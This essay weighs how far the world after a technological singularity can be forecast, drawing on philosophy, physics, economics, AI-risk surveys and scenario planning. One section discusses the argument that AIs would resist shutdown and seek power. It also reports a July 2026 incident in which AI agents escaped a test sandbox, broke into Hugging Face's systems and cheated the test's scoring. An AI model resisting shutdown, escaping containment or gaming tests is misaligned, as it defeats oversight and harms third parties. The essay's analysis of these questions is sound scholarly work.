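### What nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history is unpredictable even without superhuman minds. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) disputes the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. In the preface, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that because no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, none can predict the course of history.

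Popper supports the second premise with a point of logic, that "we cannot anticipate to-day what we shall know only to-morrow". Anyone who can state tomorrow's discovery today has already made it. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so he invents it.

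This is a good argument about the content of discoveries, but a person can predict that somebody will discover something, or what the discovery will make possible, without knowing its content. In 1961 nobody knew what Moon rocks were made of, but anyone who believed President Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing within the decade could predict that geologists would know by 1970. A doctor can reasonably expect better treatments for a disease that many laboratories are working on, even if she can't say how they will work.

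Popper wrote that his argument still allows some kinds of social prediction, such as an economic theory's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions. It rules out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects what happens.

The argument also applies to all of history, so it gives no special role to a singularity. A forecaster in 1850 couldn't have described quantum mechanics, so they couldn't have described the transistor or the internet either. A singularity might change the rate of discovery. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, a ten-year forecast would lack as much knowledge as a hundred-year forecast lacks now. Forecasting would become much harder, but it wouldn't become impossible at any particular date.

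### Changed minds and changed values

Someone might predict the events of a post-singularity world and still have no idea what it would be like to live in it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that a person can't imagine beforehand and that change what she cares about. Her best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say life is wonderful and they would never go back, but they now judge as vampires. A human can't know what it would be like for her, or compare its value with that of her present life, until she has changed.

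Paul uses the argument to question how people can rationally make such decisions, above all the decision to have a child. The book is about a person choosing her own future, not about forecasting societies. The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a related argument in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He held that a radical improvement to someone's mind could change how she values her own experiences and achievements so much that she has reason now to refuse it, even if she would be glad of it later.

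Vinge made a similar point about very long lives. He thought that a mind that never grew would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to keep growing. He told Kelly that a being a million times greater than he was would resemble him about as much as he resembled the fertilised egg he came from. His 1993 essay adds that future minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make it unclear how to apply ideas of good and evil that assume people are separate.

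These points limit what people can imagine rather than what they can predict. Nick Bostrom, who also took part in Hanson's discussion, gave the example of a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. People might correctly predict that it would exist without knowing what the pleasure would feel like. Similarly, a statistician without children can predict how much sleep new parents will lose, and becoming a father doesn't improve his prediction.

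Changed values are a more serious problem than unimaginable experiences, because a forecaster needs to know the goal to predict the result. Knowing that Kasparov is the stronger player helps us predict that he will win only if he keeps trying to. Bostrom answered that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. If it wanted to fill the universe with park benches, in his example, changing that goal would lead to fewer benches, so by its present standards it would have every reason not to change. That seems right for a machine with a single clear goal. It is much less clear for machines whose goals are as mixed and unsettled as ours, or for people who gradually enhance themselves, since people often welcome changes to their own values.

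### Small causes

Another reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on intelligence, is that tiny errors grow exponentially in some systems. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 instead of the full 0.506127, and after a few simulated months the weather bore no resemblance to the original. If an error doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once the error is a thousand times its original size, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring everything ten times more accurately would extend it by less than a week.

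Vinge wrote in 1993 that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and he thought a singularity might begin the same way. He added that people are free to choose the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Kahneman and Klein made the same point about small causes when they imagined the twentieth century without Hitler, Stalin and Mao. If an intelligence explosion takes weeks, a minor accident, such as which of two laboratories finishes first, might determine what the next thousand years are like.

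The usual reply is that the overall pattern can be predictable even when the details are chaotic. Nobody can predict the weather in Oslo on a given day in 2040, but January there will be colder than July. An agent with a goal also tends to correct small disturbances instead of magnifying them, as a navigator blown off course by a storm can still steer to the harbour.

This reply works only once it is settled who is in control and what they want. Bostrom suggested that the future may have a small number of tracks, each leading to whatever world best satisfies the values of the minds in charge. If so, small events can greatly affect the outcome before a track is chosen but hardly affect it afterwards. A forecaster in 2026 then couldn't say which future will happen, but she could describe several and what each depends on.

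### The black hole comparison

The event horizon that gave Vinge's school its name has, for a black hole of mass M, the radius

r = 2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a radius of about three kilometres. No signal from inside the boundary ever reaches an observer outside, however good her telescope is. That is the part of the comparison that suits Vinge's idea, in which the limit comes from where the observer stands and not from her carelessness.

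Otherwise the comparison is poor. Brand points out that the horizon and the singularity are different places. The known laws of physics fail only at the centre, so physicists can calculate what happens at the horizon and for some distance inside it, although they have no observations of the interior. An astronaut crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual at that moment. Physicists can also measure the black hole's mass, charge and spin from outside.

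Nobody can observe the future, but people predict next Tuesday fairly well because they have models that apply to it. Any special difficulty in predicting life after the singularity would therefore have to come from the models failing, which makes the centre of the black hole a better comparison than its edge. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge said he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, not that anything becomes infinite. This claim is much weaker than "completely unknowable", because it allows that life after the singularity can still be described.

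In the email debate that followed the comments, part of which survives in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity would recede as people approached it, like the horizon at sea. As people became more intelligent, they would see further ahead, so nobody would ever reach it. He thought that to some people alive in 1998, the builders of the internet were already beyond it. The novelist Bruce Sterling, who gave a talk on the singularity as a black hole in 2004, took a similar view of the future in general, calling it "a process not a destination" in a text published by the Long Now Foundation.

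Vinge agreed that the singularity would seem like a horizon to someone who became superhuman. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. He also thought that whoever emerged from the change might not be the same person who began it, much as an embryo doesn't experience growing up as a series of improvements to itself.

Lorrey's reply also helps only people who become cleverer as technology advances, and even they may see fewer years ahead. Suppose people can foresee the effects of two doublings of technical ability. If each doubling takes ten years, they can see 20 years ahead. If they become clever enough to foresee four doublings, but each now takes three months, they can foresee more technological change but only one year ahead. Someone who hasn't become cleverer can still foresee only two doublings, which now take six months.

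### From choices to events

The argument is valid once the missing premise is added, but chess shows that the premise is false. Without it, the argument shows only that people can't reliably foresee the particular choices of minds much more capable than theirs, at least where those choices are neither forced nor announced. Campbell was right about the story, because nobody today can describe the machines, laws or works of art of a post-singularity world in the way a novelist would need to.

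The conclusion that nothing at all can be known doesn't follow from this. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email debate, looked again at the comparison with insects, which was supposed to show how hopeless our position is. A butterfly has no idea what a lepidopterist is, but it flies away from large approaching animals, and this serves it well when the animal is a man with a net. In the terms that matter to a butterfly, its model of people is fairly accurate. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple things about superhuman minds, too, without coming close to understanding them. (The butterfly owes its model to millions of years in which its less cautious relatives were eaten, and people have had no such practice with superintelligences.)

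Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means. Few predictions are certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it would have been silly to give them equal chances. The future would be completely unknowable only if a forecaster could not call any outcome more likely than another. If she could rule out even one outcome, for example because it conflicts with the laws of physics, she would already know something about the future.

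Bostrom also objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Vinge didn't accept that consequence. He recommended particular kinds of research because he hoped they would make the outcome safer, and he told Hanson that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". Hanson had complained that Vinge's readers were using the word "unknowable" to rebuke anyone who tried. Hanson thought the future gradually becomes harder to predict, as it usually does, rather than becoming unknowable at a certain point.

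## What can still be said about life after a singularity

A forecaster can justify a guess about superhuman minds only with something that stays true whatever those minds choose, or at least across most of their likely choices. Some authors look for it in physics, and others in goals, markets or human values.

### Limits set by physics

As far as physicists know, no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person sends a question to a similar mind on the opposite side of the Earth. The answer takes at least 0.13 seconds to come back, which feels like a day and a half to the sender. Minds that fast would have a strong reason to live close together if they wanted to collaborate on anything. Between stars, the delay would matter even to us. Sending a question to the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years, so no government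 could manage a civilisation spread over many stars from day to day.

Energy sets another limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

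That amount is tiny, but we can use it to test a forecast. Kurzweil expected the world's yearly spending on computing in the mid-2040s to buy 10³⁵ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, the computers would need at least 2.9 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 14 times as much power as humanity now uses for everything. If each erased a hundred bits, they would need at least a sixth or so of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

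The calculation shows that Kurzweil's number requires either an enormous new supply of energy or machines that work very differently from today's. It doesn't refute him, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid most erasure by running its steps backwards to clear its memory. Kurzweil discusses such reversible computers.

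Guesses about what a civilisation would do within the limits are less secure. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017) that an advanced civilisation might lie dormant until the universe was far colder, then get about 10³⁰ times as much computation from the energy it had saved. Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting would bring no such gain. Today's universe still contains plenty of matter that could absorb the disorder from erased bits, and the amount it can absorb doesn't depend on how cold the sky is. Both sides accepted Landauer's limit but disagreed about whether to expect an advanced civilisation to be dormant.

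Estimates of these limits depend on what people know about the universe. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for as long as 500 million years, because no energy source he knew of could have lasted that long. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Thomson was right that energy can't come from nothing, and he allowed for unknown sources, but nobody had discovered nuclear fusion. A general law is therefore a safer basis for a forecast than a list of available resources. I am much more confident that superhuman minds will need energy than that they will have to get it from sunlight.

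Most of what people want to know also can't be worked out from physics, since an oppressive society and a very good one could use the same amount of energy.

### What almost any goal requires

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that forecasters can predict some of an AI's behaviour even without knowing its goal. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, which would help it play better. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose goal is to cure malaria or make paper clips.

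Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, which lists five means that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, having better technology and controlling more resources. In 1998, he had already predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

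Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems supporting this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a toy version, a machine can bring about any of ten outcomes if it stays on, but only one if it lets people switch it off. If its goal ranks the eleven outcomes in random order, the top-ranked outcome has a 10 in 11 chance of requiring the machine to stay on. If staying on allowed a thousand outcomes, the chance would be 99.9%.

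But developers train AI systems to want particular things, which can include letting people switch them off, so a machine's goal will not be random. The number of outcomes also depends on how finely someone divides them.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supports only part of Bostrom's claim. He assumes for the sake of argument that a rational agent's desires are random, and concludes that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that such agents would seek power, but doubts that it predicts much. Often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what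 the agent wants. A general has more power than a central banker if the aim is to hold a city, but less if the aim is to lower inflation. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any aim.

An incident in July 2026 gives some support to the general idea. During a security test, AI agents from OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat it. They broke into Hugging Face's systems as a means to a goal that had nothing to do with the company. A forecaster who accepted Omohundro's argument would have expected something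 of this kind, but could not have predicted the target or the month from it. The incident also involved only one sort of goal, a high score, so it can't show that most goals lead to the same behaviour.

### A society of copied workers

If many minds compete, a forecaster can use economics. Hanson (2016) does this in his book *The Age of Em*. An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain, and it thinks and feels as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI and that governments don't regulate them heavily. He then applies standard results from economics, engineering, psychology and other fields to work out how a society of ems would live.

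His central prediction is that wages will fall to little more than the cost of running an em. Suppose an em does work worth $50 an hour on hardware that costs $2 an hour. Whoever runs another copy gains $48 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition among the copies pushes the wage close to $2. Human workers can't live on that wage because they have to buy food.

Hanson also predicts that most ems will be copies of a few hundred people. Employers would have little reason to hire the second-best lawyer if they could hire thousands of copies of the best one at the same price, so most people would have no working copies.

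A third prediction is that the economy will double roughly every month, since factories can turn out workers as fast as computers. At that rate, it would be 4,096 times larger after a year. Someone who had put $1,000 into a fund that grew with the economy would have about $4 million, while someone with no savings and no wage would depend on charity or the state. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, though an em that runs a thousand times faster than a person would experience that as one or two thousand years.

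Reviewers mostly found Hanson's book ingenious but criticized its assumption that ems would stay so human. Bryan Caplan argued in 2016 that owners would copy the most docile minds and treat them as slaves, so Hanson gives ems far too much say in their own society. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected in the same year that competition would go further than Hanson allows. Firms that profit from workers who need less leisure or love would edit the ems to need less, until human psychology no longer described them. This is a serious objection to Hanson's method, because he bases many of his details about friendship, religion and sleep on studies of people.

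The book also assumes that emulations of human brains will arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, which now looks less likely. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map is not a working copy. Meanwhile, language models already do much of the programming at AI companies. If another kind of AI arrives first, most of Hanson's portrait will never apply.

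The argument about wages applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply, not just ems, as long as many owners compete and nobody stops them. A government that limited copying, or one company that controlled all the machines, could keep the price of machine labour high, so the prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that competition will continue.

### When no work needs people

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do all day if everything went well. He imagines a "solved world" in which technology has reached its limits, AI does what people want, and governments share the benefits fairly.

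Losing paid jobs is the smaller problem, since people could spend their time on sport, gardening or bringing up children. Bostrom thinks technology would also take away the practical reasons for many of those activities, a problem he calls deep redundancy. Nobody would have to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain, and a parent might learn that a robot comforts the baby better.

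Bostrom thinks life could still have value. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences, for example of art. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals, as mountaineers do when they climb a peak they could reach by helicopter. They would also keep some purposes that machines can't take over because those purposes involve other people. For example, if your grandmother wants you to sing at her birthday, a better singer can't take your place.

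*Deep Utopia* makes few forecasts. Bostrom assumes away war, poverty and hostile machines, and asks what would be good rather than what will happen. His idea that people could pursue artificial goals has some support today, since hundreds of thousands of people run marathons every year over distances they could drive. But those runners return to jobs and to families who need them, and nobody knows whether such goals would be enough for people if nothing depended on them.

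*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, is one of the best-known studies of people without work, and its findings are discouraging. It describes an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had more free time than ever, but loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though it had stopped charging. People dropped out of clubs and lost track of how they spent their days. But they were also poor, ashamed and worried, which nobody in Bostrom's world would be, so the study shows only that free time alone isn't enough for a good life. Bostrom would accept that.

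### What Keynes foresaw in 1930

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes addressed some of the same questions in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as it was then. He also thought that people would solve "the economic problem" and share the little remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

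Keynes's first forecast has done very well. Income per person, adjusted for prices, has grown roughly fivefold in Britain since 1930 and, depending on the price adjustment, six- to eightfold in the United States. His range implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year, so he was in effect extending the long-run pace of industrial growth, during a slump when most people expected decline. The forecast came true even though neither of his two conditions, no important wars and no important growth in population, came close to being met.

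His forecast for working hours was much less accurate. Around 1930, workers in Britain and America averaged about 44 hours a week, counting holidays as weeks of no work. Recent figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) work out at about 29 hours in Britain, 35 in the United States and 26 in Germany. Hours have fallen about half of the way to the fifteen he predicted in Britain, and about a third of the way in America.

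Keynes's forecast looks better when working hours are averaged over whole lives, because people now study longer and spend more years in retirement. Someone who works 1,500 hours a year from the age of 20 to 65 and dies at 82 averages about 21 hours a week over her adult life. But Keynes was wrong about the ordinary week of people of working age, which is what he was describing.

Output per hour has risen more than sixfold, so people could have the average 1930 income for about seven hours' work a week, but they preferred to have more. Keynes knew that some wants depend on having more than the neighbours and might never be satisfied, but he thought they would matter less than they have. He also expected people to come to see the love of money as a mild mental illness. Many people also turned out to like their jobs, or at least to need what comes with them, such as status and company.

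Income was probably easier to predict than working hours because it could rise whether people spent the money on houses, holidays or medicine, while hours depended directly on what people wanted. Aggregates are not reliably easier to predict than ways of life, since average working hours are also an aggregate, and so is world population, which von Foerster's curve got badly wrong because families began having fewer children. If claims are safer when they depend less on people's choices, Landauer's limit is the safest of those about life after a singularity, since it holds whatever people choose, and claims about what people would enjoy in a solved world are the riskiest.

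One successful forecast is still weak evidence. Growth also continued at roughly its old pace throughout the century Keynes was forecasting, an advantage that nobody forecasting beyond a singularity has.

### What researchers answer about the long run

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading AI researchers. They gave similar predictions up to the point where AI systems become autonomous developers of AI, and very different ones after that. This point looks a lot like Vinge's wall. Researchers at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at AI companies.

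In its fourth survey, from December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts pooled 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question and found a mean of 18.2%. Of these researchers, 51% put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

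On the most general version of the question, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small shift in answers could double the median because people favor round numbers. The median can be 5% if slightly under half of them answer 10% or more, and 10% if slightly over half do.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. A much smaller survey by the publication Cybernews, from October 2026, points the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of the 103 researchers surveyed expected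 a good long-run effect on humanity and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

Individual estimates differ widely from the average of 18.2%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that there is no consensus for an outsider to trust. The spread is wide even for this field. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of experts gave a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 81%. The odds for those two answers differ by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 33 for 1% and 25%.

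The answer also depends on whom one asks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, though they had chosen to attend and the question was worded slightly differently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The 10% in the title matches the latest human median but is hardly independent confirmation, because the models have probably learned from text about earlier polls.

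How a survey words the outcome also matters. "Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment" covers both a world where everyone is dead and one where everyone is comfortable but powerless. Other surveys are about much less severe outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane has caused, counted as a catastrophe.

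The 18.2% is an average of respondents' degrees of belief. It isn't a frequency like the death rate for an operation, which usually comes from counting the patients who died, because there is no such count for civilisations that built superhuman AI. Nor is it a measurement with a margin of error. Respondents' answers range from 0% to 100%, so few respondents may believe anything close to the average. The forecast can't be checked afterwards either, because humanity could be flourishing in 2200 even if the risk had been 18%, and extinction would leave nobody to check.

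Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute goes further, telling Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't turn into religious arguments. She is right about the single number, but people can examine the steps behind it. For example, two people in the same article disagree about a biological question that evidence can help answer. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much more intelligent AI tricking someone into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would probably fail because the parts have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions.

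A subjective probability can still guide a decision. An engineer who thinks a bridge has an 18% chance of collapsing would close it, and she would also close it at 2%. One reader of Hanania argued that 2% and 17% chances of extinction from AI likewise call for much the same policy. Another noted that a low estimate may already assume that governments will step in. If someone says 3% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate isn't an argument against regulating.

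### Scenarios instead of forecasts

When nobody can justify a probability, planners often write scenarios. Unlike a forecast, a set of scenarios describes several possible worlds, each consistent within itself, without claiming that any will come true. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planner Pierre Wack had managers work through a future in which oil producers cut supply and prices soared. Wack did not predict the embargo of October 1973, but when it came, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do.

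Planners often start from two questions they can't answer, but whose answers would change everything else. For life after a singularity, these could be whether a single power is in charge and whether those in charge care about people.

| | Those in charge care about people | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| A single power decides | Something like Bostrom's solved world, where people have to find their own purposes | Resources go to whatever the power wants, and people survive only if they are useful or harmless |
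| Many powers compete | Wages fall to the cost of machines, and people live on what they own or receive | Wages fall too, and people lose their property once nobody has a reason to respect it |

Each box follows from its assumptions by an argument that readers can check. None of the arguments helps predict which box the world will end up in, and a table like this leaves out mixtures and anything its author didn't think of.

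Scenarios are most useful for testing plans. Suppose a government can let people rely on wages, or tax the economy now to give every citizen shares in companies that own machines. These incomes are invented:

| | People still have jobs | Machines do nearly all work |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on wages | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Give everyone shares | $90,000 | $60,000 |

The shares cost each person $10,000 if jobs survive and bring in an extra $55,000 if they don't. On average, they are the better choice if the chance of losing the jobs is above 10/65, or about 15%. The government only needs to judge whether the chance is above 15%, which is easier than working out whether it is 30% or 70%. A cautious government might choose the shares even at 10%, because people could live on $90,000 a year but $5,000 would be a disaster.

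A vivid scenario can start to feel like a forecast. Every added detail makes a story less probable, since more things have to happen. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of coming true. Yet details often make a story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviets would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event could only happen if the first one did.

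Forecasters can combine the two methods by asking for probabilities within each scenario. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes asking its panel in May and June 2026 how likely several kinds of harm would be under specified scenarios of AI progress. If a panellist gives some harm a 2% chance with slow progress and a 6% chance with rapid progress, her answers show how much risk she thinks faster progress adds, even if she has no idea how fast AI will improve.
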